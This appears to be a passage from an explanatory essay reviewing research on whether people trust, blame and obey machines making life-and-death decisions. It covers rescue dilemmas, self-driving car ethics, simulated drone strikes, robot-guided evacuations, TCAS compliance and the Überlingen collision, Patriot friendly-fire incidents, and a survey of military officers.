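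People don't necessarily trust a decision-maker more when they blame it less. In the first experiment, people blamed the repairman more for switching the train, but also considered him more trustworthy and intelligent for doing so. Between 23 and 36 percent of participants, depending on the experiment, rejected the idea of blaming a robot or AI. Some of them set the blame slider to zero because they thought machines couldn't deserve blame, not because they approved of the choice.

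### An innocent man or two drunk ones

Sacrifice dilemmas usually compare acting with doing nothing, so people may blame a robot for letting four miners die partly because they see no point in a robot that does nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using a rescue scenario in which the lifeguard has to act. Two drunk men in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, all three fall into the sea, and the lifeguard has time to save either the two men or the fisherman.

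In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated the lifeguard's choice on a 7-point scale. They approved of a robot 1.01 points more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two drunk men. For a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and could be due to chance. Participants evidently did not want the robot simply to save as many people as possible.

Sundvall and colleagues then put a version of the story in a public survey by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which drew about 19,000 answers to each question. On a 7-point scale of acceptability, saving the fisherman averaged 6.32 and saving the two drunk men 2.94. When a motor fault had caused the crash, saving the fisherman averaged 4.93 and saving the two men 5.10, so people had only a slight preference for saving two lives over one. Respondents chose to take part and always read the drunk version first, which may have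 affected their answers to the other, but the difference between the two versions is too large to dismiss.

The researchers next varied who was drunk. They asked 912 people in English-speaking countries about a human or an android, a robot that looks like a person. Participants rated the android 0.69 points lower than the human for saving a drunk fisherman and leaving two innocent men to drown. Ratings of the two did not detectably differ when they saved two drunk men instead of an innocent fisherman, which does not match the first experiment. People seem to judge a machine more harshly than a human mainly when its choice is bad by every standard they care about, which here means both the number of lives saved and the innocence of those saved. Innocence affected ratings far more than who decided did, with saving the innocent and saving the guilty rated 2.32 points apart.

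Appearance had the opposite effect in an experiment in Helsinki from the one it had in the mine. In the mine, people treated only the humanoid robot like a man. In Helsinki, participants disapproved more of an android that saved the drunk men than of a human who did so, but they did not disapprove more of a simple drone than of the human. The dilemmas and the questions differed, so it would be premature to recommend either a human-like or a mechanical body for a machine that makes such decisions.

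The rescue results are compatible with Bigman and Gray's because people can approve of a decision while objecting to who made it. Someone might be glad that a robot saved the fisherman and still want a human lifeguard on duty.

Sundvall and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Malle and colleagues in which a human pilot or an AI is ordered to launch a missile that could kill bystanders. Participants blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying. They blamed the AI equally for either choice, and blamed it less than the pilot for disobeying. If people judge soldiers under a machine commander by the same standard, they may blame a soldier who refuses a machine's order more than a machine that refuses a human's order. However, the experiment varied only who received the order, not who gave it.

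### Whose life a car should favour

The best-known study of machines and life-and-death choices is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. Their choices suggested that people wanted cars to spare women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the experiment made people choose between victims without the option of treating both equally.

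Researchers asked more than 2,300 people in the United States and Britain whom self-driving cars should save. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent chose to save the women. When another group could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent did so. In a further study, 89.9 percent preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

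In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team argued that the wording had raised support for treating lives equally. Two of the answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only equal treatment. They suggested that fewer people would have chosen the third if it had said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tested a version that mentioned killing in the equal option, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore gender.

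Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who set sliders to show how much each feature should count. The most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment, but most users favoured the young over the old and people who crossed the road legally over those who didn't. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have biased the answers towards those choices. However, more than 99 percent of users moved at least one slider.

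The two teams therefore agree that people do not want a car to choose by gender, fitness or status, and disagree mainly about age. Law-breaking is harder to classify. In Bigman and Gray's reworded study, 53.1 percent wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law, which fits the Finnish preference for the innocent fisherman. Many people might find a machine leader that ignored guilt as unfair as one that considered gender.

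The criticism of the Moral Machine also applies to the earlier study that asked people to choose between HealthComp and Dr. Jones, because it didn't let them choose both. That study may have overstated people's willingness to let a machine decide, just as the Moral Machine may have overstated their wish to rank lives.

### Choosing who gets treated first

Medical triage means deciding which casualties to treat first, often with no right answer. In the Moment, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, studies whether people will delegate such decisions to a decision-maker whose priorities match their own. Suppose a medic has one helicopter and must choose between a casualty who will probably survive the flight and two who probably won't. A cautious medic might send the first casualty, while a bolder one might send the other two. Each might be more willing to delegate to a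 machine that would choose as they do.

Building such a machine requires a way to describe priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios in which each possible decision reflects a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion. The researchers chose attributes relevant to trust from earlier studies and interviews with triage experts. If they set a language model to be highly risk-averse, it should pick the cautious option. *DecisionFlow* (2025) likewise gives a model opposite settings for attributes such as fairness and adherence to protocol. These tests can show whether a model follows the priorities it is given, but not whether a medic would let it decide.

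Bigman and Gray's studies give mixed evidence on whether medics would accept a machine that shares their priorities. Participants objected to machines even when they knew the decision had turned out well, so knowing that a machine shares their priorities may not be enough. But most people chose HealthComp when they compared it directly with a less successful doctor, so a medic might also choose a machine with similar priorities when comparing it with a colleague who had very different ones.

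A machine that matches the medic's priorities would not necessarily reassure the wounded. A wounded soldier doesn't choose who decides on his treatment, and he may want a bolder option than the medic and her machine prefer. A similar problem arises in advance care planning, where patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which explores AI agents as patients' representatives, notes that human representatives often reinterpret or override a patient's wishes under stress. A machine could in principle follow those wishes more faithfully, but the researchers consider work on such systems to be at an early stage.

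Algorithms already help to decide who gets a transplant. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) describes kidney exchange programmes for patients whose willing donor is a poor match. The software looks for chains of donations among these patients and donors, and weighs factors such as age, waiting time and distance from the hospital. Patients at the bottom of its list stay on dialysis or die. But people set the priorities beforehand, so the software is closer to applying a rule than to using its own judgement, as a machine commander would.

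Bonnefon and colleagues also present a case for letting machines make tragic choices. Someone will suffer whoever is saved, and the person who decides may feel distress for years and face blame whatever they choose. A machine feels no distress, so letting it decide could spare people both burdens. But some of that blame may be useful. In the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal, and a commander who never has to face the families of the dead might likewise set goals less carefully.

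### What might weaken the objection

Better performance may not win people over quickly, because they expect more of machines than of humans. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a German survey in which people thought human experts got 20 to 30 percent of predictions about loan defaults and reoffending wrong, yet required machines to be wrong less than 10 percent of the time. American drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than themselves, and the typical driver believed they were in the best quarter of drivers. A machine could therefore perform far better than the average human and still not meet people's standards.

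According to Bonnefon and colleagues, a growing number of studies suggest that people who fear discrimination by humans are less averse to letting machines decide. A soldier who believes his commander gives the most dangerous jobs to members of his ethnic group might prefer a machine for the same reason, even if he thinks it has no feelings.

Participants in Bigman and Gray's 2018 study read about a "statistics-based computer system", whereas many people now talk to AI systems that can explain their reasoning. If much of the objection comes from doubt that machines can think, people who believe that these systems can think should object less. Better reasoning will do little to reduce the objection if machines' lack of feeling matters more.

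In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people did not rate a human and a machine making the same decision, so the results can't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2018. Repeating the missile story with a current AI system in place of CompNet would test this more directly, especially if researchers also measured how much people thought the system could think and feel.

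## What people do when a machine advises or leads them in danger

Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a computer deciding whether to fire a missile, but they were judging a story. Other researchers have put people in simulated air strikes, fires and shootings with a machine to advise or guide them, and recorded what they did. Participants could always decide for themselves and were never in real danger, so following the machine is weaker evidence of trust than obeying its orders in a real emergency would be. The experiments do show how readily people give up their own judgement when a machine contradicts it.

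### Firing on a robot's advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people fly 12 missions with a simulated armed drone. On each mission, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four had a tick, meaning enemies, and four a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its mark and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted. Participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

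A robot then agreed or disagreed with her. It claimed to have analysed the photographs, but it could not process images. The researchers had set it to disagree on half of the missions, whether or not she was right. She chose again between enemies and civilians and rated her confidence again. The robot commented on her second choice, and she either fired a missile or withdrew. Nobody told her during the simulation whether her answers were correct.

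To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. Participants also learned that enemies left alive would harm civilians, so they could not avoid blame by never firing. In interviews afterwards, they said they had taken the decisions seriously. Their choices were consistent with this. They were less willing to change a first answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies", so the robot found it harder to talk them into a strike than out of one.

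The first experiment had 135 undergraduates, and the second had 423 American adults who took part online. When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98 or 99 percent of the time. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. After a disagreement, 61.9 percent of the decisions to fire or withdraw in the first experiment, and 66.7 percent in the second, followed the robot's view over the participant's own first answer.

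Many people deferred to the robot without being convinced. In the first experiment, those who reversed an answer were about as confident in the new one (48.4 on average) as they had been in the old one (48.9). In the second experiment, confidence rose only from 50 to 54.

The robot's body made little difference to how often people reversed their answers. In the first experiment, the robot was either a humanoid 1.75 metres tall, standing two metres from the participant, or a projection of the same height, and the researchers detected no difference between the two. This was surprising because an earlier experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues had found people more willing to throw books in the bin for a robot in the room than for one on a video link. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9 percent of their answers for an animated humanoid, 68.9 percent for a box-like machine that talked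 in the same way, and 65.1 percent for the same machine when it showed its verdicts as text. Conversation therefore added three or four percentage points, and a human shape apparently added nothing further.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. They also acknowledge that it was not particularly stressful and that they did not test soldiers or police officers. Someone trained to identify targets might be less willing to change her first answer, or might have learned at work to accept the software's advice.

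### How much accuracy the robot cost

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports that people's first choices were right about 70 percent of the time and their final choices about 50 percent. That drop is larger than random advice should cause if people reverse two-thirds of their choices when the robot disagrees. Suppose people fly 120 missions and their first choices are right on 84. The robot agrees on 60 missions, where people keep their choices and get 42 right. It disagrees on the other 60, where people also started with 42 right choices and 18 wrong ones. Reversing two-thirds of each spoils 28 right choices and corrects 12 wrong ones, which leaves 26 right. The total is 68 right out of 120, or about 57 percent.

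In general, if $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers and $r$ is the share that people reverse when the robot disagrees, then advice that disagrees at random half the time gives

$$\text{final accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-r) + (1-a)\,r\right]$$

The figures of 57 and 50 differ because the lower one covers only the missions on which the robot disagreed, which were half of all missions by design. The press release omits this restriction. The table shows the published figures beside the worked example. Its last column is an estimate based on the assumption that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed.

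| | First answers right | Reversed when the robot disagreed | Right after a disagreement | Right on all missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| First experiment | 72.1% | 58.3% | 53.8% | about 63% |
| Second experiment | 65.0% | 67.3% | 41.3% | about 53% |

In the first experiment, people did better than the formula predicts because they were more willing to drop a wrong answer than a right one. The published figures imply that they abandoned about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. They evidently had some sense of when they were guessing, which protected them a little from bad advice.

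The second experiment's figures are slightly inconsistent. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, they would have been right 44.8 percent of the time after a disagreement. The researchers report that people kept right answers more often than wrong ones, so accuracy should have been higher than that, but the published figure is 41.3 percent. At least one of the figures may come from a different set of missions. The loss of accuracy is large either way.

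It would be unfair to call the participants careless, because in the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at this task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. If the robot had been right 90 percent of the time and they had been right 70 percent of the time, it would have been right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, like the machine at the truck driver's dry forks, and they should have sided with it. The robot warned them that it could make mistakes, but that warning is consistent with being right 90 percent of the time.

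A robot that disagreed with participants on six of 12 missions would hardly have looked faulty to them, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it might have. The participants were unsure of themselves, and someone who thinks she is right only 55 percent of the time should expect to disagree with a 90-percent-accurate robot on 46 percent of missions. The participants did show automation bias, because they relied on advice that was in effect random. They wrongly assumed that an unfamiliar robot was competent, and they had no way to check.

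### Following a robot through smoke

A few years earlier, researchers at Georgia Tech had tested whether people would follow a robot out of what seemed to be a burning building (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them students, each followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

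The volunteers shut the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article while artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The robot was pointing away from the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs.

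Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had just watched it get lost. The three who ignored it must therefore have been among the other 16, who took part in smaller tests of different failures. Georgia Tech reports that people questioned the robot's directions only when it made an obvious mistake during the emergency itself, as it did in some of those smaller tests. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

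People had some reason to follow the robot out of the back, because the hallway they knew was full of smoke and a machine labelled as an emergency guide might have been leading them to a clearer route. The dark room is better evidence of automation bias, because people could see that it was a bad way out, but very few people faced that choice.

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports what the volunteers said afterwards. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Some thought the smoke was part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but did not feel in immediate danger. When asked about trust, 81 percent said that following the robot meant that they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done. If so, a questionnaire given after an emergency may not measure trust separately from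 behaviour.

### The same choice in an online maze

People were much quicker to abandon a failing robot on a computer screen. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which online participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot either led them straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight, and it behaved the same way in both mazes.

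In one version, participants could earn a one-dollar bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, a message announced an emergency, and participants read that they would survive only if they got out before a 60-second countdown ended. The table compares the two versions with the smoke-filled building. For the mazes, it includes only people who had used the robot the first time.

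| Setting | Followed again after good guidance | Followed again after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a bonus | 83% (25 of 30) | 70% (42 of 60) |
| Maze with an emergency | 97% (29 of 30) | about 50% (of 60) |
| Building with real smoke | 100% (13 of 13) | 93% (27 of 29) |

The bottom row comes from Wagner and colleagues, who count standing beside the robot as following it. Their total is one higher than Robinette's.

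In the bonus maze, only 40 percent of the robot's users said they trusted it after it failed, but 70 percent chose it again. Some thought a poor guide was better than none, and others were curious to see what it would do. In the emergency maze, trust and use both fell after the robot failed. Fewer people chose the robot for the first maze in the emergency, 70 percent compared with 85 percent when only money was at stake. Many said they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine, and Bigman and Gray's participants felt much the same about missiles and surgery.

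A simulated threat to life made people more careful about a robot on a screen, but people facing real smoke followed a robot they had seen fail. The groups differed in too many ways to attribute the contrast to realism alone. One notable difference is that people in the maze were asked whether to use the robot and had time to answer before the clock started, while people in the building opened a door and found a robot already pointing the way.

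Whether people follow a robot may also depend on what others around them do. The volunteers in the smoke had no crowd to follow. In a later simulated evacuation, held online, a robot that had made mistakes pointed one way while a crowd of animated characters ran the other, and about 78 percent of participants went with the crowd.

### A gunman in virtual reality

Staging a convincing fire is difficult, and ethics boards limit how frightening it can be. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality alternative. A participant meets a physical robot in the laboratory, then puts on a headset and sees a virtual copy of the room and the robot. The virtual robot takes her on a tour of two university buildings, supposedly to collect her opinion of them.

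In the first building, the robot tells her that she may go anywhere and leaves her to explore for two minutes. She also learns that she can leave through any exit she sees. The researchers included these steps so that nobody would later follow the robot just because the simulation seemed to require it. In the second building, the robot gets lost twice. Then she hears shots and screams, a student is killed in front of her, and a window shatters nearby.

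For some participants, the robot then announces an emergency and powers down, which shows what people do without advice. For the rest, either a humanoid or a more machine-like robot asks them to follow it, recommends hiding instead of leaving through a nearby exit, and finally leads them towards a distant exit close to the gunman. Meanwhile, other people in the building escape through the nearer exits in plain view. The researchers measure how far each participant follows the robot.

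The group without advice is an improvement on the smoke experiment, which had no such comparison. It is especially useful for judging the effect of the advice to hide. The room's large whiteboard makes a good hiding place, so some people would probably hide there whatever the robot said. Walking towards the gunman is much harder to explain without the robot's influence.

Holbrook and colleagues report that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier experiments with physical robots, but they give no figures. The researchers were also adding a suit that stimulates nerves and muscles, so that a virtual injury would hurt. This would give participants a reason besides wanting to do well to avoid bad advice, though pain in a laboratory is much less serious than the risk of being shot.

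### Why people follow

Uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for why people changed their answers. In the first drone experiment, people who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The gap was also 17 points in the second experiment. People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests that they hoped it had seen something they had missed. Social pressure seems to have added little, since people still changed about two-thirds of their answers when the machine showed its verdicts as text and never reacted to their choices.

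Georgia Tech's researchers suggested that people saw their robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under the time pressure of an emergency. Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The drone pilots usually deferred to the machine even though they had no time limit on their answers. In the emergency maze, where people could see a countdown, half of them still stopped using the robot after it had failed them.

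A more promising explanation for the smoke experiment is that people did not see a choice. Many told the researchers afterwards that they had not noticed the exit sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that this may not count as trust, since their definition requires a person to recognise an alternative. If so, human judgement would be a less reliable safeguard against a machine leader, because someone who is free to refuse, and even has good reason to, may still go where the machine points without looking anywhere else.

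Feedback matters too, but people have to see that it is relevant. The drone pilots got no feedback, so a useless robot could keep influencing them through all 12 missions. In the maze, people saw the robot fail at the same job they were about to give it again. The guide robot in the smoke had failed to find a conference room, and some people may not have seen that as much evidence of whether it knew the exits.

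People may also have trusted the researchers more than the robot. Many volunteers who followed the guide robot said that it must have known more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. One participant in the maze wrote that they trusted the programmers, not the robot. The experimenters had also chosen the drone robot as the participants' partner. The same objection applied to the file-renaming experiments, but it is stronger here because a university would be in serious trouble if its robot really led students into a fire.

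But people can grant a robot's request even when nobody has vouched for it. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70 percent of the time, and individuals about 80 percent of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They were doing a favour rather than obeying an order, though, and may have thought a bomb very unlikely.

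The drone and smoke experiments did not test a human in the robot's place, so they cannot show that people defer to machines more than to other people. All 42 volunteers might have followed a stranger in a fire warden's jacket out of the back door. The drone robot also gave no orders. It told participants that the final decision was theirs, and after a disagreement they kept their own answer about 42 percent of the time in the first experiment and 33 percent in the second. With real orders, a penalty for refusing should lower those figures, while real deaths might raise them.

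## Machine instructions in the cockpit and in combat

Airline pilots already take orders from a machine in situations where a wrong move can kill everyone on board. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells a crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and international rules require the crew to comply. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes TCAS in *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022) as a last-resort safety net that works fully only if pilots respond promptly and accurately.

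TCAS provides better evidence about obedience than the drone and smoke experiments, because its orders are binding and the danger is real. But it directs only how an aircraft climbs or descends, usually for less than a minute, and everyone on both aircraft benefits if the crews obey. A machine commander might order someone to take a risk for the sake of others, which TCAS never does.

### How TCAS gives an order

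About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It works out the distance to each aircraft from how long the reply takes, and the closing speed from how the distance changes. The time left until the aircraft are closest is then roughly

$$\text{time left} = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Two aircraft that are 2.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots are 25 seconds from their closest approach. If they are also too close in altitude, the crew usually hears "Traffic, traffic" first, which warns them to look for the other aircraft and prepare for an order. The order, called a resolution advisory, comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude.

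To choose an order, the software projects both flight paths and compares the separation that climbing and descending would produce, assuming that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds. It gives priority to manoeuvres in which neither aircraft crosses the other's altitude, and then to the mildest one that gives enough room. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew hears "Climb, climb" and the other "Descend, descend". An instrument shows the required vertical speed, which is 1,500 feet a minute for a standard climb or descent. At that speed, each second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet, so a pilot who reacts after 12 seconds instead of five ends up with 175 feet less.

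### The collision at Überlingen

In 2002 the rules were unclear about what a pilot should do if TCAS and an air traffic controller gave opposite orders. On the night of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was alone at two workstations while technicians serviced part of his equipment. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

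The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The controller, who did not know this, repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between a machine and a human controller who had a radar screen and the authority to direct them, so calling their choice algorithm aversion would be misleading. German investigators later found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the other crew obeyed TCAS.

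TCAS gives the two crews coordinated orders, so a pilot who ignores hers also undermines the one the other crew is following. She therefore has reason to obey even if her judgement is better than the machine's, because the other crew cannot know what she has decided and a collision may result. The same reasoning would apply to a machine that directed a convoy or an infantry attack, but much less to one that gave a single worker a task.

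In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, says pilots may disregard an advisory only if something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as high ground or a stall. American rules also let a crew disregard one if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they will stay clear of it.

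### How often pilots obey

Pilots are legally required to follow TCAS, and their own lives are at stake, yet they often respond late or wrongly. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski examined radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38 percent of advisories as followed. In 58 percent of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, reports that pilots flew in the opposite direction in 34 percent of cases, which leaves 24 percent in which they did too little or nothing.

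Some of these pilots were only slow to respond. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, though pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. But compliance with the plainest orders, to climb or descend, never exceeded 30 percent, however long the order lasted, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even with a generous margin, and up to 22 percent went the wrong way.

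The results also depend heavily on how researchers define compliance. Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* that pilots complied fully in 68 percent of simulator runs, but were in compliance for an average of 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration. According to another European estimate, pilots fail to follow only around 11 percent of real advisories. A pilot who climbs at 1,000 feet a minute when told to climb at 1,500 has obeyed in the ordinary sense but would fail a strict test, while one who descends has disobeyed by any definition.

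Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why. A pilot who descended after hearing "climb" might have distrusted TCAS, misheard it, been startled, or seen an aircraft that she believed, rightly or wrongly, had triggered the alert. Pritchett and Fleming found that a training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Some pilots therefore probably fail to comply because they lack practice.

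*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) reports that a number of aircraft fly over central Europe every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives warnings but no orders. The European study could not establish directly how much any of this reduces safety, and mid-air collisions between airliners remain very rare. But it does show that formal authority is not enough to make people obey a machine promptly. An army that put a machine in command would have to train soldiers to carry out the machine's orders, even if the soldiers had no objection to them.

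One remedy is to have the aircraft carry out the order itself. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the guidance on the pilot's display. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, automatic responses made full compliance more common, but they greatly reduced the time in compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

### A fighter that takes the controls

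The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up, rather than telling the pilot to do so. This is useful because the pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from a hard turn. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that the US Air Force began installing the system in F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. The system, which contains no machine learning, predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a map of the terrain, and at the last moment rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

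The pilot has no order to obey, so she shows acceptance by leaving the system on. Pilots could easily have switched it off. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said a single mistake would probably make pilots do so. Hobbs and Li also note that false alarms and needless interventions lead people to switch automation off, and that people tend to expect automation to be perfect at first and lose trust quickly when it errs.

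The designers therefore gave Auto-GCAS three goals in order of priority: to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions, which was its main purpose. The system waits until a pilot would already have pulled up, so it should rarely interrupt one who is flying low on purpose. When it does act, the pilot can usually see afterwards that she was about to crash. It always performs the same manoeuvre, and Hobbs and Li report that operators think better of a system that behaves as their instructors said it would.

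A machine leader could also behave predictably and explain its limits, but it could not avoid interfering, because its job is to direct people. Its successes would be harder to see, too. A pilot who wakes up in a climbing aircraft knows what the machine did for her, but a driver sent down the north road may never learn whether the south road was under fire.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

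The case is less clear than that summary suggests. The recorded data showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military one. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an air attack. Some of them may therefore have misread the system's output as confirming their fears, rather than distrusted it. More trust in the system would not have helped them.

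During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March the software of a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at radars. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both people on board. On 2 April Patriot software mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and a Patriot missile destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the army had run the system largely automatically and trained its operators to trust the software.

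A machine that is very accurate overall can still be unreliable when it recommends firing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles. Its software identifies every missile correctly but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, so it classifies 99.9 percent of objects correctly. It will raise 20 missile alarms, 10 of them for friendly aircraft. Operators who fired on every alarm because they trusted the software's overall accuracy would be firing at friendly aircraft half the time.

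This makes a human veto more useful for alarms than for the machine's decisions as a whole. If the machine is right 99.9 percent of the time, a person must be more than 999 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one before her veto improves accuracy. When half of the alarms are false, she only has to be more likely to overturn a false alarm than a real one. A sensible rule could therefore let the software dismiss objects alone and require a human to check the alarms. But an alarm leaves very little time for checking, and a crew that wrongly dismisses a real missile may die.

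These disasters do not show which mistake is more common. Investigators study fatal cases, and hardly anyone records the times when a crew was right to overrule or follow a machine.

### What officers say they would trust

Surveys of military personnel are rarer than polls of the public, but they reach people who might work with such machines. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services choose future generals and admirals. Lushenko reported nearly 100 good responses in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, and noted that the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

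Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Nine attributes varied at random across the descriptions. After each description, the officer rated his or her trust in the technology on a five-point scale. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. Because the attributes varied independently, he could estimate each one's effect on trust.

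| Attribute | What varied | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | None detected |
| Purpose | Strikes, intelligence, protection or relaying messages | Intelligence +0.07 and, less certainly, protection +0.05, compared with strikes |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | Maximum +0.11, compared with moderate |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed or full | Full −0.09, compared with mixed |
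| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 upwards | Highest number −0.31, compared with 0–2 |
| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | Low when the technology saved fewest |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | High +0.05, compared with medium |
| Regulation | None, American or international | International +0.09, compared with none |
| Other users | China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia | None detected |

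Civilian deaths lowered trust far more than any other factor, by more than a point on the five-point scale. One officer wrote that civilian casualties would be acceptable if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a point, and by more when the technology carried out strikes. Officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology that shared control with a person, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible.

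Average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Lushenko emphasises international regulation. Officers evidently wanted some oversight, whoever provided it. Use by rival countries had no detectable effect on their trust either, although support among the American public rose when pollsters mentioned rivals. The polls, however, asked whether the country should develop such weapons, while Lushenko asked whether officers would trust them.

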